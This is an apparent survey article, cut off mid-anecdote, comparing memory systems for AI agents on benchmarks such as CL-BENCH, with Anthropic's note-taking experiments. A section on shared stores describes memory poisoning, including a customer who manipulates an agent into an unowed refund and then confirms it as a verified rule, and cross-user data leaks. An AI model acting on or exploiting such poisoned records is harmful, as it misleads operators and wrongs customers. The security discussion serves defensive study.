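The researchers have a commercial interest in Spark. They released their harness, protocol and data, so others can check the arithmetic, and the published attempts reproduce the hold rates. A bigger limitation is that the study compares Spark only with an agent that has no memory, so it cannot show whether Spark works better than another memory system or a text file of all the corrections.

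Each condition also ran only once, and memory can make an agent's results less stable. Luck on an early task changes what the agent stores, which affects later tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated whole runs of two memory methods on web-browsing tasks three times each. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than without.

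One of the two methods was ReasoningBank, which writes general lessons from both successes and failures. On WebArena it raised the success rate by 1.5 points when tasks came in the benchmark's usual order, which puts easier tasks first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the rate by 4.5 points.

Tablan and colleagues accept that their intervals cover only the choice of tasks, not the variation between runs. They argue that this variation is small because lessons from one task hardly affected the others. The gain from corrections is large and appeared with both models, so a repeat would probably show it again. Verdicts raised the number of successful conversations from 25 to 40 out of 388 with one model, and a repeat could show a considerably smaller gain.

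### When the verdict is wrong

The benchmark's verdicts and corrections are always right, but a real customer may forget to reply, and a supervisor may overturn a correct decision. Tablan and colleagues leave noisy feedback out of their study. They say that other parts of Spark, such as ranking records by trust and pruning the store, deal with it, but they do not test this.

Some of their restrictions would make the effects of wrong verdicts worse. A mistaken verdict of success would enter the store as a verified rule, which later agents are not allowed to contradict, although they can save a separate note about the conflict. After a verdict of failure, the agent must also lower the trust scores of the records that supported its actions, so a mistaken verdict would lower the scores of good records.

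In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured how one unlucky result can mislead an agent. The test used 256 invented routine jobs, such as sending invoices, each with a choice of two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In the scripted previous run, an agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run using ReasoningBank's instructions, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. The fresh session could see the full record of past runs, so it could have checked the lesson against it.

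Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was clear in six models and small or absent in the other five, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was also much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent.

Changing the writing instructions helped. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge a decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the rate of the worse choice fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when a single instruction covered both successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. By contrast, Spark's harness requires a warning after every failed verdict.

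A memory system can also wait for more evidence before it changes anything. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) tests DeMem, which reorganises its memory only when the feedback passes a confidence threshold. When the researchers randomly flipped 10% or 20% of the feedback bits, DeMem's answers got gradually worse, but at 10% it still beat its strongest rival. Another approach is to check each lesson before storing it. In an experiment in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), 80% of the candidate lessons were correct. Two separate checks raised that to 96.5% among the lessons that passed, but also rejected 18% of the correct ones.

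How much a wrong lesson matters depends on how readily the model follows what it reads. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, call this readiness suggestibility:

suggestibility = accuracy with truthful critiques − accuracy with misleading critiques

Each model answered questions after reading a critique based on the correct answer, and again after reading one based on a wrong answer. Across 42 combinations of models and datasets, the more suggestible models tended to gain more from memory (rank correlation 0.402).

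That correlation holds when the baseline is a model with no memory. When the baseline was a model that read similar past questions and their correct answers, without critiques, the correlation fell to 0.077, which is indistinguishable from zero. So suggestibility helps explain whether a model benefits from feedback at all, but not whether written lessons add anything to plain examples.

The same openness makes false feedback dangerous. On a task of ranking items by several conditions, GPT-5 scored 81.6% without critiques, 100% with truthful critiques and 26% with misleading ones.

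### Reading another model's memory

Operators change models often, so it matters whether a store built by one model helps another. Tablan and colleagues let each model read the store the other had built from corrections, but not write to it. Mistral Large gained 22.4 points with Sonnet 5's store, rising from 6.4% to 28.9%. Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points with Mistral's store, rising from 24.8% to 31.4%, even though Mistral was much the weaker model.

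The difference in size comes mostly from how much each store contained. Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that the Mistral baseline never solved, while Mistral had solved only seven that the Sonnet baseline never solved. On those tasks, each reader succeeded in just under a third of its attempts.

Mistral Large also did better with Sonnet's store than with its own, with which it solved an average of 17.0% of tasks. But it built its own store from nothing during the test and was solving 23.7% of tasks by the fourth round, so the averages overstate the gap between the two stores. Like the exam memory that MemRL passed to another model, both stores came from the same tasks used to test the models, so the gains are only weak evidence that the stores would help with new problems.

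Memories copied from another model can also lower performance. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, summarised a 32-billion-parameter model's work into a memory and gave it to smaller models. On a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 52.2% without memory, 60.0% with a memory of its own work and 50.6% with the larger model's memory. On programming problems, its score fell from 42.7% to 34.1%. A small Llama model dropped from 27.4% to 18.8% on the mathematics problems.

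Chang and colleagues explain that a summary of one model's reasoning mixes facts about the task with that model's habits, such as shortcuts that a weaker model cannot follow. They therefore have different models attempt the same problem, then store only how the successful attempt differed from the failed ones. With this memory, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 67.0% on the mathematics and the Llama model reached 42.4%.

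This probably also explains why the banking stores transferred well. After a failure, the model copied the actions in its rule word for word from the benchmark's solution, so the rule contained little of the model's own style. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. Claude corrected transcripts using rules written by a MiniMax model, mostly general advice to make fewer changes, and its error rate fell from 6.68% to 6.08%. If a procedure does depend on the abilities of the model that wrote it, it can be adapted before transfer. *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes a method that compares a strong and a weak agent on the same tasks and rewrites the skill until it suits the weak one.

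### One store, many readers

A store that many agents read spreads mistakes as efficiently as good rules. If one agent writes a false rule about refunds, every agent that retrieves it may apply it the same day. Ding and colleagues warn that bad records can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the store.

Attackers sometimes plant bad records, which researchers call memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents do best on long tasks when they write to memory often and retrieve from it freely, but that these settings also give attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against malicious instructions in an agent's input only partly cover memory.

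Customers can corrupt the agent's memory through their feedback. Tablan and colleagues give a customer's confirmation as a real-world example of a verdict, but a customer who has talked the agent into a refund he was not owed is likely to confirm that the case is solved. The harness would then store the refund as a verified rule. Spark's filters are meant to keep out malicious records, but the banking study contained none, so it is not evidence of how well they work.

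A shared store can also leak private information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study in which agents disclosed one user's details to another because they searched a shared pool of records. Dividing the store by user, filtering records by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each blocked the leak. These measures would not stop a false rule about refunds, because a general rule belongs to no single customer and every agent is supposed to read it.

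## Memory systems against the full history: Continual Learning Bench

Tablan and colleagues compared their memory service only with an agent that had no memory. But a memory system should also beat the simplest alternative, keeping everything. In that setup, the harness never resets the conversation, so before each step the model reads every earlier request, action and result. The agent therefore can't lose details to summarization or miss the right record because a search ranked it too low.

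The drawback of keeping the full history is how much the model has to read. Suppose each finished task adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and the model reads the history once per task. It reads about 1.6 million tokens over 40 tasks and about 6.5 million over 80, so doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the reading. Providers' discounts for recently processed text lower the price of each token but don't change this pattern. Eventually the history fills the context, and old material can interfere with the model's work before then. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found that agents work less reliably in sessions that continue without a reset.

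*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) compared a full-history agent with several dedicated memory systems. Its benchmark, CL-BENCH, is the independent test on which ACE did poorly. The paper calls the full-history agent "ICL", for in-context learning, although an agent that reads notes or retrieved records also learns in context.

### Six sequences with something to learn

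CL-BENCH has six domains, each with one sequence of related problems.

| Domain | Sequence | What the agent does | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Reports which channels transmitters occupy | Which transmitters exist, including those silent now |
| Codebase | 19 bug reports | Fixes bugs in two Python projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
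| Cohort studies | 20 data sets | Estimates survival with an invented disease for 36 groups of patients | How patients' traits affect survival |
| Database | 40 questions | Answers questions about product reviews | How the tables are organised |
| Poker | 120 hands | Plays against opponents that follow fixed rules | Each opponent's habits |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Predicts furniture sales in three cities | Growth rates and the effect of prices |

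Every sequence had to meet three conditions. First, the agent had to start well below the best possible score, lacking knowledge that general training could not supply. Second, the problems had to share hidden structure that the agent could discover and exploit. Third, the early problems had to produce evidence, such as error messages or scores, that helped with later ones. Asawa (2026) explains in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that a series of mathematics competition questions would not qualify, because solving one doesn't necessarily help with the next.

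Two or three specialists in each field then checked whether the sequence was realistic and whether an agent with memory should improve over time. They spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review.

### A database that changes halfway

In the database domain, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products in three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. It doesn't receive a description of the ten tables, so it has to explore them with queries in SQL, the standard database language. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. The score for a correct answer is

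1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer scores 0.

Asawa and colleagues gave the database problems that are common in real ones. Column names are cryptic abbreviations. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two categories. Electronics has no table of product attributes. One column of average ratings is out of date and mostly empty.

The eighth question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers that electronics is "g2" and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent without memory needs two or three queries to rediscover this, so it scores 0.87 or 0.80 if it answers correctly.

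After question 20, a database migration makes some of what the agent has learned false. The migration renames the musical instruments attributes table, so a query for the old name fails with an obvious error. It also adds a column of updated prices for electronics but keeps the old column, so an old query still runs and returns an outdated price, which is easy to miss. Review dates for musical instruments move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear. The agent has to abandon the outdated lessons and keep the ones that still hold, such as which prefix belongs to which category.

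### Measuring the gain

Asawa and colleagues calculate the gain over the no-memory baseline separately for each problem. The gain on problem t is

gₜ = (reward with memory) − (reward without memory)

This removes the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the underlying model from the comparison, because both affect the two rewards alike.

The six domains use different units, from big blinds in poker to forecast accuracy, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

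normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

If an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1.0, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, which is a normalised gain of 25%. On the real database questions, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged about 0.21 without memory and 0.55 with it, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

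An agent can have a high gain because it does badly without memory. In the cohort studies, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve systems tested but the lowest reward. It scored −1.58 without memory and −0.78 with it, which was still worse than guessing that every group survives at the same rate. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures every system against the same reference, GPT-5.4 without memory.

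### What the numbers separate

The systems differ in what they carry from one problem to the next. The notepad holds notes that the model updates at every turn and reads at the next. Mem0 extracts facts after each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains its playbook. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each keep one long conversation and condense it when it grows too long. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times, except Codex, which they ran once. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

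| System | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
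| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

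Asawa and colleagues conclude that the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the table shows only that none of the memory systems clearly beat it. The intervals for the first five rows all overlap, so their order is uncertain. Mem0 and the full history, both using GPT-5.4, had the same gain at the same cost, and the full history's lead in reward is smaller than its margin of error. Claude Code came second, but its single long conversation is close to a full history.

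The evidence against ACE and the notepad is stronger. With the same model, ACE cost more than three times as much as the full history and had less than half the gain, though even here the two intervals just touch. With Sonnet 4.6, the full history had a higher gain than the notepad and a much higher reward.

The averages also hide large differences between domains. The table below gives normalised gains in percent, calculated from the total rewards Asawa and colleagues publish for each domain.

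| Domain | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 71 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Database | 25 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Spectrum monitoring | 24 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Codebase | 23 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Cohort studies | 7 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Almost half of Sonnet 4.6's headline gain comes from the sales forecasts, the shortest sequence, which has only 12 problems. Mem0 did better than the full history on the database problems, where the useful lessons are short facts about tables and columns. The full history did better on the spectrum and sales problems, where the agent has to combine many observations.

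Memory hardly helped in poker, and sometimes did a lot of harm. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds over the 120 hands when it started each hand without memory of earlier ones, and 115 when it kept a notepad. An expert strategy that knows each opponent's rules would win about 1,140.

The confidence intervals leave out error in the no-memory baselines, because Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once and treated its score as exact. GPT-5.4 without memory scored 8.1 on the codebase as Mem0's baseline and 10.0 as ACE's. The two harnesses differ, but some of this gap is probably chance. If Mem0's baseline had also been 10.0, Mem0's gain on the codebase would have been 12% instead of 27%, and its average gain over the six domains would have been about 2.5 points lower. Running each baseline twice more would have cost much less than the five runs with memory did in total, and would have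 made the gains easier to compare.

### Stability and plasticity at the start of a new stage

Each sequence consists of stages, such as the questions before and after the migration, or the hands against one poker opponent. When a new stage starts, the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on. After the first problem, it also has feedback from the new stage. Asawa and colleagues use this to split the normalised gain in two:

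stability = f · (gain on the first problems of stages) / (maximum − average without memory)

plasticity = (1 − f) · (gain on all other problems) / (maximum − average without memory)

Here f is the share of problems that come first in their stage, and both gains are averages. The two parts add up to the normalised gain. Positive stability means the agent carries useful knowledge into a new stage, and negative stability means it applies old lessons where they no longer fit.

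The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning, though it adapted less well to new information. The full history and Claude Code had the most plastic learning. ACE, and the full history with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated problems within a stage.

This can happen with ACE even though its Curator only adds rules, because a rule can stay in the playbook without helping at the start of a new stage. CL-BENCH's stability mostly measures how well knowledge transfers to changed conditions, rather than whether old abilities survive. Only the poker sequence returns to an earlier stage, when the agent meets two of its opponents again.

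The sizes of the two parts are also hard to interpret. In the database sequence, only two of the 40 questions come first in a stage, and the agent has no experience when it answers the first of them. Even a perfect answer to the other, the first question after the migration, would add only about 2.5 points of stability. On the spectrum scans, the formula allows at most about 4%, yet Asawa and colleagues report 13.5% for Opus 4.7 with the full history, so they may have left out the weight f in that example. Comparing systems with each other is safer than comparing a system's stability with its plasticity.

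### Early beliefs and recent results

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep wrong conclusions they had drawn early in a sequence, even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. In the database domain, for example, an agent might decide from the first few questions that every price is in dollars, then blame its later wrong answers on something else.

Other agents made the opposite mistake and put too much weight on the latest result. One agent forecasting furniture sales scored 0.945 and decided that it had predicted too many sales in New York. It forecast that sales of a king-size bed frame there would stay between 227 and 230 a year for the next five years. It then scored 0.936, concluded that it had predicted too few, and forecast 321 bed frames for the following year, rising to 580 four years later.

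The score fell by less than one point and covered 75 forecasts at once, so the agent could not tell from it whether the forecast for one bed frame in one city was too high or too low. The agent still inferred the direction of the error from the score twice, and the second time it dropped its first conclusion. Nakayashiki found a similar weakness when agents wrote lessons from a single unlucky result.

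In the cohort studies, an agent had relevant notes and didn't use them. The 15th data set did not include some of the traits that define the 36 groups of patients, such as family history and the level of a certain protein. The agent had seen these traits in earlier studies, but it decided that 28 of the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same three survival rates. It scored 0.005, where a perfect model would average 0.162. Under Li and colleagues' four conditions for a useful record, the notes survived and reached the context but did not enter the model's reasoning.

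No system has yet found the hidden structure in the cohort studies. The specialists judged that the structure can be learned, but Asawa and colleagues report no human score to confirm this.

### Tens of problems, not thousands

The most important limit of CL-BENCH is that its sequences are short, at 12 to 120 problems. At that length, using the full history is still cheap. With GPT-5.4, the 40 database questions cost $1.00 with the full history and $2.00 with Mem0. A customer-service agent could handle 40 cases in a morning, and after a year its history would be far too long for any context window. Asawa says the sequences may have been too short to expose the limits of the full history, and his group plans longer ones.

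*Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) takes this objection further. Like CL-BENCH, it compares an agent that works through a long series of questions, here about a Formula 1 database, with the same agent reset before each question. But it reports the later part of the series separately instead of averaging over the whole run. The paper argues that the full history's lead does not last, because the history that holds the agent's knowledge of the tables also makes each further question more expensive. The study did not include Mem0 or ACE, so it is not evidence that they would do better on the same questions.

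The average over a short run can also be misleadingly low. An agent that spends its first ten questions building good notes looks poor over 40 questions, but the notes could make up for that over 4,000. *ContinualSkillBench* has somewhat longer sequences, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally improved the agents' performance, but the gains varied widely by model and domain.

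Asawa and colleagues ran Mem0 and ACE only with GPT-5.4 to limit cost. They also did not test any method that updates the model's weights.

### Results since June 2026

As of 25 November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original twelve systems. Snorkel AI, which developed the benchmark with researchers at Berkeley and Wisconsin, had already added GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 to other leaderboards. Some of the benchmark leaderboard's figures differ from the paper's. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code now ties with the full history at a gain of 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain of 22.4% is now higher than the full history's 18.9%, and the notepad's gain has doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%, a change much larger than its confidence interval. The full history still has the highest reward with both models.

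Other researchers have used the same sequences with newer models or methods. Anthropic ran its own tests on the database questions, and *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses all six domains to test a method called RIKA. In their work on routed memories, Philip and colleagues include the full history among five kinds of memory, and a router chooses among them for each problem. Another kind is a version of ReasoningBank, and others are statistical models that update numerical estimates as evidence arrives, which suits problems like the sales forecasts, where one new score should change a prediction only slightly. Philip and colleagues chose the five kinds while developing the system on CL-BENCH and fixed the list before the final tests, so their choice may suit these domains better than others.

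Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, made the same comparison between a persistent agent and a reset one on machine-learning research. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem to build the best predictive model and could submit as many solutions as it liked. The problems came in sequences of three to five that shared some structure, such as traffic forecasts for different road networks. The persistent agent kept its conversation and files, so it carried something close to a full history.

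Memory made all five agents faster. Qin and colleagues averaged each agent's best score so far over the 30 minutes. With memory, this average rose by about 21 points out of 100 for both Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. The newer Opus 5 gained 7.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.1, while GPT-5.4 gained only 3.0. Much of the rise may come from submitting a first solution sooner, since an agent scores zero until then. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with memory. If that solution scored 80 points, the time saved would by itself raise the average by about 25 points.

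Memory hardly improved the final solutions. The persistent agents were 24.0 points ahead on average after a quarter of the time, but only 1.2 points ahead at the end, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished with slightly lower scores with memory than without. Qin and colleagues also gave agents written insights from related problems, insights in shuffled order, or none. The relevant insights changed how the agents started and what they tried, but did not reliably improve the final result. CL-BENCH's database and codebase scores similarly reward speed, so a gain there partly means that the agent reached the same answer in fewer steps, which is still useful to many operators.

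Some newer benchmarks do not isolate the effect of memory. In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents work through 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels. The exam compares agents that get feedback and a second attempt after a failure with agents that get neither. Both groups keep their memory, so the median improvement of 5.3 points is the combined effect of the feedback and the second attempt. *SCLATE* (2026) compares three agent harnesses, each with its own memory or an added system such as Mem0, across ten models. The models differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory, so CL-BENCH's results for GPT-5.4 with Mem0 may not hold for another model.

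### Controlled streams and older definitions

CL-BENCH's designers made sure that every sequence had something to learn, but did not vary how much the problems had in common. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, varies this overlap. In its controlled streams, later tasks are designed to reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an early research question might ask who founded a company, and a later one where its founder studied. Its naive streams do not guarantee that earlier work will be useful. The tasks cover coding, online research, and language understanding and reasoning.

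Shu and colleagues found that memory designs were hard to tell apart on naive streams, while controlled streams separated them more clearly by plasticity. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. This agrees with Asawa's point that a sequence of problems is not by itself a test of learning. Operators therefore cannot assume that gains measured on a controlled stream will carry over to ordinary work, where tasks may have little in common.

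Ding and colleagues list the two benchmarks among several studies in which simple baselines matched or beat memory systems, and call the question this raises "uncomfortable for the whole field". They report that naive streams hide the harm memory does, but Shu and colleagues found that such streams can reveal it.

Earlier work instead defined stability and plasticity by which tasks an agent can solve. Liu, Si and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that learns from its own attempts at web tasks in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*. After each task, a model extracts from the transcript descriptions of web pages, with their addresses and likely uses, and general procedures, such as how to reach a named forum. Before the next task, a model reads all the stored records and picks up to five of each kind for the agent. With GPT-4o, this raised the success rate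 on WebArena from 24.3% to 33.2%, and to 36.7% when the agent also started with records from human demonstrations.

WebArena's tasks come from templates, with up to five similar tasks each. To avoid counting near-copies as new abilities, Liu and colleagues counted a template as solved if the agent solved at least one of its tasks. They then compared the agent with its no-memory baseline on the forum website:

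stability = share of the baseline's solved templates that the agent with memory also solves

plasticity = 100% + newly solved templates as a share of the baseline's

The results were 93% and 141%. The agent kept 93% of the templates the baseline solved and added new ones worth another 41%, for a total of 134% of the baseline. This matches the rise in solved templates from 44.7% to 60.0%.

These definitions are easy to understand, and an operator could apply them to any set of repeated tasks. Agents often fail at tasks they solved before, even when nothing has changed, as the no-memory baselines in the banking study did, so a stability of 93% does not mean that memory made the agent forget the other 7%. Liu and colleagues would need a second run of the baseline to tell forgetting from chance.

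The two definitions can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. If an agent learns the database before the migration, then answers the first question after it with an outdated price, CL-BENCH would count this against its stability, because the agent wrongly applied old knowledge in the new stage. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, its stability could still be 100%, as long as it solved every kind of question that the baseline solved. An agent that follows outdated rules can therefore look perfectly stable if the test only includes tasks where those rules still work.

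The three studies agree that the proper comparison is with the same agent without its accumulated experience, and that experience helps when later tasks use what the agent learned in earlier ones. They differ on how much a dedicated memory adds. Liu and colleagues found a clear benefit from it for only 6% to 17% more input tokens, but they did not test an agent that kept its full history instead.

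## Notes revised between sessions: Claude's memory and the case for raw logs

When an agent's history outgrows its context, a harness can keep every log outside it and let the model look things up. Developers disagree about how much work the model should do on those logs in advance. Anthropic has its model Claude take notes as it works and revise them between sessions. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, describes its experiments with this approach. On 2 December the company Hatchery argued that a strong model does best when it simply searches its own raw logs.

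### Four layers and an offline pass

Anthropic defines memory as the knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, where a session is one run of the agent with its own context. This excludes weight changes, in-context learning and compaction. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese-language account of the article, describes four layers.

| Layer | What it holds | How a later session uses it |
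|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full log of requests, actions and results | Claude searches them to check what happened |
| Notes | Rules, plans and observations that seemed worth keeping | Claude opens the relevant files |
| Wiki | Pages on single topics, with links between them | Claude follows the links to the details |
| Injected context | A short text with the most important points | The harness loads it before the session begins |

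Unlike with retrieval, Claude doesn't have to search for the injected text or even know it exists. But the text takes up tokens in every session, and one wrong line can mislead Claude in all of them. Claude Code's documentation also warns that the model follows long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file, which works as an index to the rest.

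Dreaming, which Anthropic launched in May 2026 as a research preview for its hosted agents, maintains these layers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) defines it as a scheduled review of past sessions and stored memories that extracts patterns and curates the memories. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that compaction works on a single conversation, while dreaming can draw on the sessions of several agents. Dreaming could therefore detect a mistake that each agent made only once. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, lists its jobs as correcting notes, building the wiki, moving valuable memories to the top layer, organising memory around a goal, and filling gaps that earlier sessions left.

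Anthropic took the idea partly from sleep-time compute, a term introduced in 2025 by researchers at Berkeley and at Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents. Long reasoning keeps users waiting, so the researchers had the model reorganise its context in the idle time between requests. Anthropic also cites McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly's theory of replay in the brain, but because Claude's weights stay fixed, a set of files takes the place of the theory's slow learner.

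Suppose the invoice agent has noted that Brandt's extra charges never need checking. During dreaming, the model compares the note with the transcripts, finds that the accountant exempted only the fuel surcharge, and corrects the note.

Claude Managed Agents offers some protection if a dreaming pass damages a good note. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, an audit log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can roll back changes. They can also make a company-wide store read-only while keeping each user's store writable, which would stop one customer's conversation from changing the rules for everyone. A separate feature, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, leaves storage to the developer.

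### Deciding what to write down

An agent has to choose what to record before it knows what it will need, so Anthropic treats a note as a prediction. Claude saves a rule because it expects the pattern to recur, and a verified fact because it expects a later session to use the fact without rechecking it.

Anthropic used the database questions from CL-BENCH to compare how well its models learn from their own notes. Claude started each question in a new session with only a folder of notes from earlier ones. After answering, it saw the correct answer and could write to the folder. The ideal routine after a mistake is to record it, guess the cause, test the guess, and save the result as a rule for later questions.

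Sonnet 4.6 saved only untested hypotheses, a few in each of many scattered files. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after the grader accepted them and wrote corrections for the others. Opus 5 was the first to turn its guesses into tested rules and save them. Most of its entries contained a rule, the reason for trusting it, the answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also saved tested rules.

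A Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), gives the average scores for the newest models. The last column shows the normalised gain, calculated with CL-BENCH's formula using a maximum score of 1.

| Model | No memory | With notes | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |
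| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |

The notes helped all three models a lot. The 5.5 models gained less than Opus 5 because they did better without notes and finished at about the same level with them. Opus 5.5 with no memory scored higher than the score of about 0.55 that Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 got with memory in Asawa and colleagues' tests, though the two harnesses differ. Anthropic compared the notes only with having no memory. The full history and Mem0 also beat that baseline on these questions, so the result is not evidence that notes are the best way to keep what the agent learned.

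Anthropic then varied the instructions. Telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 that a memory folder was available was enough to clearly improve their scores. When told to record only failures, both models lost most of that gain, probably because the scoring deducts points for every exploratory query. If Claude needs five queries to find a correct answer, it has not failed, so it would save nothing and the next session would have to repeat the queries.

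Older models needed more direction. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, and it seldom tested its guesses about what had gone wrong. Adding one sentence that told it to read the files first and then test its hypotheses explicitly nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read the notes first nine times out of ten without being told to. The same memory system can therefore look useless with one model and valuable with the next. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only brief guidance, which is to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth remembering.

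### 413 files and one badge

Claude again had a folder it could read and write while playing Pokémon Red, a long game in which players collect badges as they progress. Anthropic compared the folders of two models after each had taken about 10,000 steps.

Sonnet 3.7 had saved nearly everything, with a file for each battle, each item and each character it met. It had 413 files in 225 folders and had earned one badge in the game. Its records kept going out of date as the game changed, and it spent more and more effort reading and tidying them. Around step 10,000 it started its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it made no moves in the game while it created six files and deleted nine.

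Fable 5, a much newer model, had earned four badges and kept nine files in two folders, plus one main file. It saved only what the game would not show it. The screen always displays the player's money and position, so notes about them are redundant, but a plan is lost unless Claude writes it down. The main file held the current goal, plans for the coming gym battles and Fable 5's own rules for using its memory. One folder held routes and the other tactics. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

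The number of badges is weak evidence about the notes, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model in every other way too. Anthropic would have had to run each model without a folder, or give one model the other's notes, to separate the effect of the notes from that of the model. The 17 steps of filing are better evidence, since they show directly how upkeep can take steps away from the task.

Even Fable 5's notes may contain superstitions. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the rhythm of its button presses and the next throw worked, so it recorded that it should change the rhythm after more than three failures. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so the eighth throw might have worked anyway. Nakayashiki's agents made the same kind of mistake when they drew lessons from one unlucky result.

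### Correcting a wrong map note

A false note does more harm than a missing one if later sessions trust it. Anthropic found a clear case in the same game at Mt. Moon, a cave system that the player enters from the west and leaves on the east. A player who steps off a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the earlier road and can't climb up again.

Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as a landmark, but wrongly noted that it was on the east side of Mt. Moon. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided that it had only walked too far west and was still on the east side.

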